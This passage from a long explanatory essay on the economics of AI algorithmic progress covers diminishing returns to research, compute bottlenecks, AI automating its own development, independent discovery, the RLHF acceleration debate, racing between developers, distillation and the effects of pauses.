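These results are consistent with the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to accelerate, while Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead if they continued. A feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress now could strengthen as AI takes over more tasks.

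Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles. He counts only staff in his central figure for research effort. Including compute for experiments would lower the return on efficiency from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether extra AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

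### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' spending to study how easily AI chips and researchers can replace each other. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If replacing one with the other is easy, companies should have responded by spending a larger share on chips. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

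The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers depends on what counts as an experiment. When experiments are measured by raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute led companies to use 2.58% more compute per researcher. Any value above 1 suggests that plentiful AI labour could compensate for scarce chips.

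They then counted how many experiments a company could afford at close to the scale of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

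The data aren't enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They concede that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

The two versions lead to very different forecasts if AI systems do all the research labour on a fixed stock of chips. The table includes an intermediate case in which labour and compute each keep a constant share of research spending.

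| How labour and compute combine | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Labour easily replaces compute | r > 1 |
| Constant shares, labour one-third | r > 3 |
| Labour is useless without more compute | β < 0 |

The last case requires ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The middle case is also hard to satisfy, because estimates of r that count both staff and experiment compute range from about 1 to 2.

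Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This is true of an experiment of fixed difficulty, such as training a model as good as GPT-3. But as they acknowledge, it doesn't help if useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the experiment and for the full training run by the same proportion.

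Their stronger reply is that researchers could learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. If AI researchers kept improving such predictions, the number of informative experiments could rise without new chips. They might also design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones sooner, and work more on prompting and the software around a model, which need little training compute. But small experiments miss ideas whose benefit appears only at large scale. The most important disagreement between the two sides is probably whether prediction from small runs can keep improving.

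*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, models research on technology in general by assuming that labour's share of spending stays constant. Labour accounts for about 70% of US research and development spending, so they give cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7. With laboratories and equipment held fixed, 100 times as much cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by 100^0.7, or about 25. If labour accounts for only a third of an AI company's research spending, the same formula multiplies the company's research effort by less than five.

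### What the laboratories report

AI companies report that AI does a large and growing part of their work. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Chan and colleagues also quote a less precise account from Google, which says it uses AI to different degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

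None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. If programming takes a third of the time in a research project, making it instantaneous speeds up the project only 1.5-fold. More lines of code may also just mean longer programs. Technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4- to 2-fold, well below Anthropic's fourfold figure.

A more direct test is whether capabilities are improving faster than before. METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2023, but the acceleration began well before coding agents such as Claude Code, which came out in 2025, so it is weak evidence that AI has sped up its own development.

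As ideas become harder to find, steady progress requires growing research effort. AI may supply some of that growth, so a steady trend wouldn't rule out a contribution from AI. But a fourfold rise in total research effort, on top of the usual growth in staff and chips, should produce a visible acceleration.

Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calibration for this, so it is not independent evidence. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

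### Forecasting errors

The simplest mistake is to extend the efficiency trend without also extending the growth in research effort behind it. Ten more years of threefold annual growth would make algorithms 59,000 times as efficient, and if r is 1, research effort would also have to rise 59,000-fold. Someone who doubts that companies could hire on that scale must either expect slower progress or believe that AI will do most of the research. The opposite mistake is to predict a slowdown from limits on chips or hiring without considering how much AI labour could add to research effort.

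Another easy mistake is to estimate r with one measure of effort and apply it to a forecast of another. If effort is measured by OpenAI's staff, which grows 2.3-fold a year, threefold annual growth in efficiency gives an r of 1.3. Applying that r to the combined growth of staff and experiment compute, about 3.2-fold a year, predicts that efficiency will grow 4.5-fold a year. Over five years, this mismatch alone raises the forecast gain from 243-fold to about 1,900-fold.

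A sudden rise in effort can also mislead forecasters. If AI doubled research effort overnight, the faster progress of the first few months would look like a new trend, but depletion would slow progress again unless effort kept growing faster than before.

A forecast that AI will automate its own development does not imply that progress will accelerate. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but it would not if depletion were strong enough. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of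 predicting events) gave 8%. Clark had seen nine more months of progress, but both forecasts could be right, because a system could build its successor without doing so any faster than people had.

Faster progress in algorithms might also not carry over to everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI might quickly become much better at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but keep improving at its old pace in work that depends on slow feedback from the physical world, such as biology. Even a correct forecast of algorithmic efficiency would then be little help in predicting when AI could run a clinical trial.

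## How much a single capability gain changes

If researchers mine ideas rather than conjure them, as Karnofsky argues, a discoverer's contribution is the time by which an idea arrived early. This gives a simple measure:

effect of a gain = effect per month × months brought forward

Suppose a new training method saves developers $10 million a month, and somebody else would have found it eight months later. The discoverer is responsible for $80 million of savings, even if developers go on using the method for decades. Similarly, if a gain brings a dangerous capability forward by two weeks, the harm is the loss of what people would have achieved with two more weeks to prepare.

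How far a new method moves the whole field forward depends on how much it adds to efficiency, so a method that arrives eight months early doesn't bring all later AI systems forward by eight months. The ordinary improvements that Amodei describes raise efficiency about 1.2-fold. If efficiency triples every year, the field makes that much progress in ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.17 years, so publishing such an improvement puts everyone about two months ahead at first.

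### How a head start shrinks

In the integrated Jones law, A^β rises in step with accumulated research, so a gift of ideas is equivalent to research that nobody has to do any more. Suppose somebody publishes ideas today that are worth six months of progress, research effort triples every year, and λ is 1. If R is today's effort, the rest of the field will do this much research over the next t years:

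R × (3^t − 1) ÷ ln 3

The gift is worth the first six months of that, which is 0.67 × R, or eight months of research at today's rate. After t years, the field has got as far as it would otherwise have got at some later time, t + τ, where τ (tau) is the remaining head start:

3^(t + τ) = 3^t + 3^0.5 − 1

Dividing by 3^t gives

3^τ = 1 + 0.73 ÷ 3^t

The head start is 2.4 months after one year, 0.9 months after two and nine days after three. It shrinks because it comes from being given a fixed amount of research, which the rest of the field can do faster and faster. That research would have taken six months at the beginning, but takes less than one month two years later.

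This is an illustration from the equation, and nobody has measured such a decline in AI. The decline doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find, because β drops out of the calculation. The head start shrinks only because outside effort grows. The table shows how many months of the head start remain under different assumptions.

| Outside research effort | At first | After one year | After two years |
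|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grows 20% a year, λ = 1 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Triples every year, λ = 0.5 | 6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Triples every year, λ = 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Depletion does shrink the advantage in efficiency. If β is 1 and effort triples every year, the gift initially makes algorithms 1.73 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, falling to 1.24 times after one year and 1.08 times after two. If β were zero, the advantage would stay at 1.73-fold, but progress would accelerate so quickly that this advantage would equal less and less time's worth of progress.

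### When the head start lasts

A capability gain can matter more for the investment it attracts than for the ideas it contains. Suppose a new model persuades investors to put 5% more into AI research than they otherwise would have, every year from then on. The field then approaches a lead of ln 1.05 ÷ ln 3 = 0.044 years, or 16 days, and this lead doesn't shrink. After three years, it is larger than what remains of the lead from the gift of six months' progress.

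The head start also lasts longer if AI progress feeds back into research. In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the pace depends only on how efficient they already are. A single gain worth six months of progress then makes everything afterwards happen six months sooner. If people and chips also contribute, the lead shrinks only if their contribution grows. For example, if that contribution doubles every year and better AI multiplies it, a six-month lead shrinks to 1.7 months after two years.

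The calculation also assumes that a field missing one idea makes up for it by finding others, but some ideas may have no substitute. If an idea would halve the cost of training regardless of what else researchers discover, the field stays more than seven months behind until someone finds it. Without an idea like the Transformer, which saves more as training runs grow, the field would fall further behind every year. How long such a gain matters, from weeks to decades, depends on how soon someone else would have had the idea.

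### Would somebody else have found it?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. It concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on a single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person made needs explaining. One explanation, from Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, is that inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

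But a list of coinciding discoveries leaves out everyone who worked on the same problems and failed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged that nobody knows how many researchers have to try before a solution becomes likely within a given period. If funders cut the number to one to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. He added that people often overlook a discovery until somebody makes it again, so the second discoverer may still be needed. Merton thought that even a genius could be replaced, but only by a large number of less talented scientists.

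These lists don't measure how common independent discovery is either. Clancy looked for studies that do in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biologists, who register the shapes of proteins in a database before publishing, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years is above 50%.

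Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it will still be missing after twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main ideas of science are fairly sure to be found, but the lesser ones are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them.

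Even at a 10% chance per year, half of such ideas would take more than six and a half years to reappear, which is slow by the standards of machine learning. The chance is probably higher in a field as crowded as AI, but nobody has measured it. The studies also estimate the chance that somebody else would find the same result, while a developer who wants cheaper training only needs a result that saves as much.

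Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found much higher rates in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 and looked for other people who worked on them or described a mechanism that might plausibly have worked. He found such people for 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. The list includes some inventions whose importance people recognised only later, so Potter thinks Clancy's worry about them may be exaggerated. He hasn't calculated a separate rate for them, though.

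But counting multiple inventions doesn't show how much time an inventor saved. Potter's examples include the mechanical reaper, which inventors in England and Scotland tried to build more than thirty times between 1786 and 1831. Many people clearly had the idea, but someone who had built a working reaper in 1786 could have brought the invention forward by decades.

### Coincidences and long waits in AI

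The variational autoencoder is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery in machine learning. It is a neural network that learns to compress data into a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the method online in December 2013. Less than four weeks later, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted essentially the same one. If either group had given up, the method would have appeared at most a few weeks later. But the case is famous because of the coincidence, so it can't show how often simultaneous discovery happens.

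Other ideas in machine learning have taken much longer to develop. Even with many researchers in the field, at least eleven years passed between the first attempts to grow a network during training and when Chen and colleagues discovered that the saving from doing so increases with compute.

A long wait for an invention can mean that the necessary materials didn't exist yet, or that the ingredients were available but nobody had thought of combining them. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs came across the patent when it applied for its own in 1948. Being 22 years early achieved very little, so this is a good example of what Karnofsky means by a miss. By contrast, the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist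 Charles Townes thought of combining them, according to a passage by Potter that (Roughly) Daily quotes. Anyone who had combined them earlier could have brought the maser forward by years. Townes himself may have saved little time, because Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same principle in the Soviet Union at about the same time.

Isolation can also show what happens when a community lacks an idea. The mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy uses this example to show how far the two countries' mathematics had diverged during the Cold War.

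The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 looks like a striking coincidence. In August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force. On 5 September, OpenAI's agents proved the same of the Navier–Stokes equations. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its result 12 hours after Buckmaster announced his.

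But the two efforts were not independent. OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster suspects closer contact. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he was using an approach that almost nobody else had taken up, and he had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

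OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work. It says it gave different groups of agents versions of the problem with and without an outside force, which would explain why some studied the forced version. Its agents also proved that the Euler equations can break down without an outside force, a different result from the pair's. But OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

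Even by OpenAI's account, the search began when it did because of a rumour. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long the world would have waited without Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the problem. It is better evidence that a gain attracts effort. OpenAI estimated that a similar search would have cost a customer $15 million. Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warns that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort, which may lead mathematicians to stop sharing promising directions. If they do, each discovery will take longer to reach other people, so publishing one will save them more time.

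AI systems may also make duplicate discoveries much more common. In July 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Scientific American reports that both credited the main ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model that OpenAI had just released. The teams have since discussed merging their papers, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. The newsletter *AI #170* reports that after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry, Anthropic's Mythos turned out to be able to disprove it too, sometimes with the same argument.

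The cryptography teams consulted the same model, so they are not independent in Merton's sense. But the case shows that when thousands of people have access to a capable model, the first to ask it a question may bring the answer forward by only hours or days. Most of the time saved is then due to whoever trained the model. The Mythos result is weaker evidence, because Anthropic tried the problem only after OpenAI had solved it.

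### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Some AI safety research makes AI systems more useful, and critics argue that this research does harm by speeding up AI development. The best-known dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

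Part of his defence is that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field, mostly aren't trying to speed it up, and work in areas where each extra person adds less. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

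Christiano also argues that progress now partly displaces progress later. Without RLHF, people would have taken longer to see what AI could do, and spending would have grown slowly at first, then faster and more abruptly once they did. He would rather see the first AI systems that transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion developers would still have plenty of room to scale up suddenly. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

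This could be right if the head start shrinks over time. Suppose a gain worth six months arrives today, and dangerous systems are about two years away. If effort triples every year and λ equals 1, the next generation of systems arrives six months sooner, but the dangerous ones arrive only 0.9 months sooner. Safety researchers therefore have about five more months to study the next generation before the dangerous systems arrive. If AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips, both arrive six months sooner, so researchers get no extra time to study the next generation and have six months less to prepare.

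Some preparation, such as training new safety researchers and passing laws, doesn't depend on having advanced systems to study. It takes time however capable AI is, so people have less time for it whenever dangerous systems arrive sooner. If those systems arrive a week early, lawmakers lose the final week beforehand, when many more people are likely to be working on AI risk than in 2018. Christiano thinks losing a week mattered little because few people were working on AI risk that year, but his reply is convincing only for work where researchers can make up the time later by studying better systems.

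One critic in the comments also questioned whether progress has to catch up at all, since people could collectively decide not to rush later either. In that case, a delay now would also delay dangerous systems. Christiano's argument therefore depends on a forecast that developers will speed up after a slow period. That is plausible if only a mistaken view of what AI can do is holding them back, but less plausible if something else, such as regulation, would have changed their plans in the meantime.

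The longest exchange was in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. He doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, because the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

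Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that people would have noticed the improvement by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Two successive OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. The first was trained on answers that people had rated highly, and the second was trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest, and a commenter who had used both regularly found it less clear than the gains from earlier training. The two models may also have been trained on different data. Another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the first model.

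Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided another test in early 2023. It often behaved badly, and commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, pointing out that the chatbot repeated itself more than some earlier models that also lacked RLHF.

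The two sides disagreed less once they compared the $10 billion with total AI investment. Habryka estimated that total at $200–500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would have been an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The Jones law implies a similar effect. If research effort triples every year, permanently raising it by 2–5% produces a lasting lead of 7 to 16 days.

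Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards powerful AI than most investment does, so it would count three to five times as much. Applying that multiplier to the same calculation gives a lead of about 3 to 11 weeks. The rest of his estimate depends on a small chance that ChatGPT had a much larger effect by drawing Google and Microsoft into a race. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller.

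Another commenter argued to Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference to AI progress or to safety, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI. He answered that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. The time-based measure supports his answer. Both the benefit and the harm come from having RLHF earlier, so the question is which was larger during that time.

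The intended benefit was an earlier start on harder safety problems, but Christiano admits this went less well than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. He had expected these methods to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have worked on something else until the models were good enough, and he considers this the most convincing argument that his work on RLHF had little impact.

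## What depletion implies for racing

Developers and governments care about who gets powerful AI first as well as when it arrives. If ideas get harder to find, the leading developer spends the most on each new one, and followers can often copy it for less, so a lead is expensive to keep. But if AI systems do enough of the research, a small lead could grow instead.

### Two developers and one stock of ideas

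Suppose two developers work through the same ideas in the same order. λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, so the next three take 200, 400 and 800. The leader has finished three doublings, which took 700 researcher-years, and the follower has finished two, which took 300. Each has 200 researchers.

If the follower has to find everything for itself, it stays 400 researcher-years behind, which is two years at this level of effort. Depletion still narrows the gap in efficiency, because the leader's next doubling takes four years and the follower's takes two. The leader starts twice as efficient as the follower and is 1.5 times as efficient two years later.

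Now suppose the follower can copy an idea with a quarter of the researcher-years the leader needed to find it. Each year it can then copy ideas that took the leader 800 researcher-years, so it catches up in eight months. Depletion makes copying more valuable, since copying saves 75 researcher-years on the first doubling and 600 on the fourth.

Secrecy slows the follower down. If each idea takes a year to leak, the follower closes half the gap in four months and then gets no closer, because it has copied everything that has leaked and finding anything more takes the full research effort.

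| Copying | Follower's lag after two years | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1.5 times |
| Possible after a year | 12 months | 1.2 times |
| Possible at once | None | Equal |

A follower can stay a year behind the leader with only 50 researcher-years a year, a quarter of the leader's budget. If the leader doubles its spending, it gets more efficient sooner, but the follower can still stay a year behind by doubling its own budget. In this model, a leader can lengthen its lead in time by keeping secrets for longer, but not by doing more research.

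Real followers may explore different ideas and find some the leader lacks, which the leader can then copy. Followers may also benefit less from what they copy, because ideas such as the Chinchilla rule save less on smaller compute budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

### When a small lead grows

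The result changes if each developer's own AI systems do all its research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2 and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes about seven months, efficiency after t months is

A = 1 ÷ (1 − t/24)²

The follower moves along the same path three months later. The table compares this with a case where r is 0.5 and efficiency initially grows at the same rate.

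| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage in efficiency if r = 2 | Leader's advantage if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 12 | 1.6-fold | 1.14-fold |
| 18 | 2.3-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 21 | 4-fold | 1.10-fold |
| 22.5 | 9-fold | 1.10-fold |

The follower is three months behind throughout. When progress accelerates, though, three months contain more and more progress. (The formula gives infinite efficiency at 24 months, so some limit must take over before then.)

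Copying still helps the follower. If the follower could adopt the leader's ideas one month after their discovery, the leader's advantage at 21 months would be 1.8-fold instead of 4-fold. For copying to help much, the delay before ideas leak has to be short compared with the time efficiency takes to double. A four-month delay matters much less when efficiency triples in a year than when it doubles every few weeks.

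The calculation also assumes that the follower can't use the leader's AI. If the leader sells access to its best model, the follower can use the same model for its own research, which removes the main reason for the gap to widen. A leader that expected acceleration would therefore have a reason to keep its best model to itself, or to limit what customers can do with it, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

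Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill between companies into large differences in power.

### What economists say about races

Economists have studied similar races for land, fish and inventions, and mostly conclude that people start too early and spend too much.

*First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock, 1986) uses farmland to illustrate a 1968 model by the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn less than that now, but 200 in some future year, rising by 10 a year after that. The best time to move is when the West starts to pay better. But the plot goes to whoever arrives first, so somebody will move a year early and accept a small loss to secure the later gains. Somebody else will then move two years early, and so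 on. At an interest rate of 10%, the winner arrives ten years early, by which point the losses from moving early cancel the whole gain from the land.

AI companies face a similar choice. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $330 million next year for the same result. A company that goes ahead now pays an extra $670 million to have the model a year sooner. This may be worthwhile for the company, but part of its benefit comes from winning customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which is no gain to the world.

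Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which several identical firms invest in research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If one firm alone would need ten years on average, the first of five firms making the same effort independently would succeed in two years on average. Each firm considers its own chance of winning but ignores that it reduces the others' chances, so each spends more than would be best for the group, and too many firms enter. With more competitors, each firm spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

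Races can also distort what people work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, consider two researchers who choose between two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 150 and the other 100, and each researcher has an independent 50% chance of solving whichever they work on. If they split up, the expected total value is 125. If both choose the better problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it, so the expected total falls to 112.5. But both still choose it, because each expects about 56 from sharing the better problem and only 50 from switching to the other.

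The loss grows over time, because a good problem that nobody has solved will still be there next year. A planner would be in less of a hurry to solve it, while competitors rush because a rival may solve it first. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that races can also pull firms towards easy but less valuable projects. If either effect applies to AI, developers may all be working on the same quick improvements while a less fashionable line of research has too few people.

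One remedy is to give somebody the exclusive right to develop an opportunity. *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (Kitch, 1977) argues that patents already do this, and compares them to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found ore at the surface could claim the right to dig there without showing that a mine would be profitable. Anyone who came second got nothing, however much they had spent. The owner had to do some work on the claim every year to keep it, and could sell it. Similarly, an inventor can patent something that barely works. Xerography was patentable in 1937, but the first commercial copier came out in 1950. During those years, the patent holder could coordinate the search for improvements so that people didn't repeat each other's work.

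Kitch thinks ideas need this more than fisheries do. Fishing crews can see each other's boats, and an absence of boats suggests that the fish are gone. But a firm can investigate an idea in secret and fail without other firms finding out, so the next firm repeats its mistakes.

### Which of these assumptions fit AI

Kitch's point about secrecy fits AI companies. The NanoGPT contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and if the same is true inside companies, each company is probably paying to repeat many of its competitors' failures. The crowding argument also fits, since nobody owns an unsolved problem in machine learning. Hopenhayn and Squintani think ordinary patents can't fix the crowding because a patent rewards people only after they have solved a problem. Kitch would reply that a patent on an early, crude solution covers much of the later work.

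However, it is hard to see how anyone could claim algorithmic ideas before discovering them. Haddock points out that a government can assign ownership of the seabed before anyone is ready to drill there, because it can describe the seabed. Nobody can describe the next decade's inventions, so an authority could not auction the rights to the successor to the Transformer. Giving one developer control of the whole field would avoid this problem and end the race, but it would also create an enormous monopoly.

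The assumption that the winner takes everything fits AI less well. A company with the second-best model still has customers, unless an acceleration makes its model worthless. Ideas also differ from fish in that everyone can use the same one. When one developer finds a better training method, competitors lose the chance to be first, but they can still use it if they learn of it.

Competition in AI also benefits customers and other researchers, while Barzel's example of the farmers includes no such wider benefits. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations are worth about twice as much to society as to the companies that make them, so on average there may be too little research even though companies race. Whether there is too much AI research depends largely on the dangers of going faster, which none of these models includes.

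### How far behind followers are

The best evidence on lags compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025 the lag had been about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

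Other measures give longer lags. In computer security, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

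The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train for tests they can see, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Companies also choose which results to publish. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published its own results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5.

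The lag between open and closed models also depends on whether we measure it backward or forward in time. Epoch AI's four-month figure goes back to when closed models were as good as today's open ones. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, open models would need about seven months to reach closed models' current level.

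All these figures are for released models, so they leave out any lead that exists only inside a company. Still, followers seem to be months behind rather than years. DW (2026) reports that Chinese developers used to be up to five years behind American ones.

A steady lag could mean that followers copy after a delay, or that they do their own research equally fast but started later. Comparing training compute helps to tell these apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, that would explain only about a threefold reduction in six months. Either copying from stronger models or training aimed at the benchmarks could account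 for much of the rest. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative.

### How ideas leak

Some ideas spread because people publish them, as with Muon. Others spread when staff change jobs. By Habryka's account, RLHF moved from OpenAI to Anthropic this way. There is little good evidence of how much of the catching up happens through job moves.

A follower can use distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, without knowing how the leader built that model. It only needs to be able to query the model. The follower gets the results this way but doesn't learn the method. Keeping the method secret is not enough to protect a lead once the model is on sale.

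American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use limit how far customers may use it to build competing models.

It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese developers' catching up is due to distillation. Their lag is longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, as we would expect if they had copied the skills that tests measure and missed others. But training for public tests would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

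A better test would be what happens when American companies block large-scale distillation. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese models should fall further behind within a few releases. If papers, job moves and the companies' own research matter more, the lag should hardly change, and blocking access would do little to protect an American lead.

### Pauses and overhang

Racing makes it hard for any developer to stop, even one that thinks the risks justify stopping. The effect of a pause depends on what else stops with it.

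Under the Jones law, the passage of time alone doesn't change efficiency. If a developer stops research for a year and then resumes with the same staff and chips, it starts from the same efficiency and improves at the same rate as before, so each later improvement comes a year later than it would have.

But if staff and chips keep growing during the pause, the delay shrinks after research resumes. If effort triples every year and λ and β are 1, efficiency t years after the start of a one-year pause is 3^t − 2 once research has resumed, compared with 3^t without the pause. Efficiency rises 7-fold in the first year after the pause, instead of 3-fold. The delay is twelve months when the pause ends, less than three months a year later, and less than one month a year after that.

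People call this stored-up progress an overhang. Larger training budgets would add to it. If the supply of chips grows fourfold during a one-year pause, the first new model can use four times as much compute as the last one, with no model of intermediate size.

Larger budgets also make more ideas worthwhile. At fourfold growth a year, budgets would grow 100-fold in a little over three years. That would raise the Chinchilla rule's saving from 1.2-fold to 3.4-fold, or from 3.4-fold to 18-fold. If such rules were still undiscovered when a pause of that length began, developers would probably find them soon after it ended, and progress would be faster for a while.

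A pause could instead stop the growth of compute and let research continue. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

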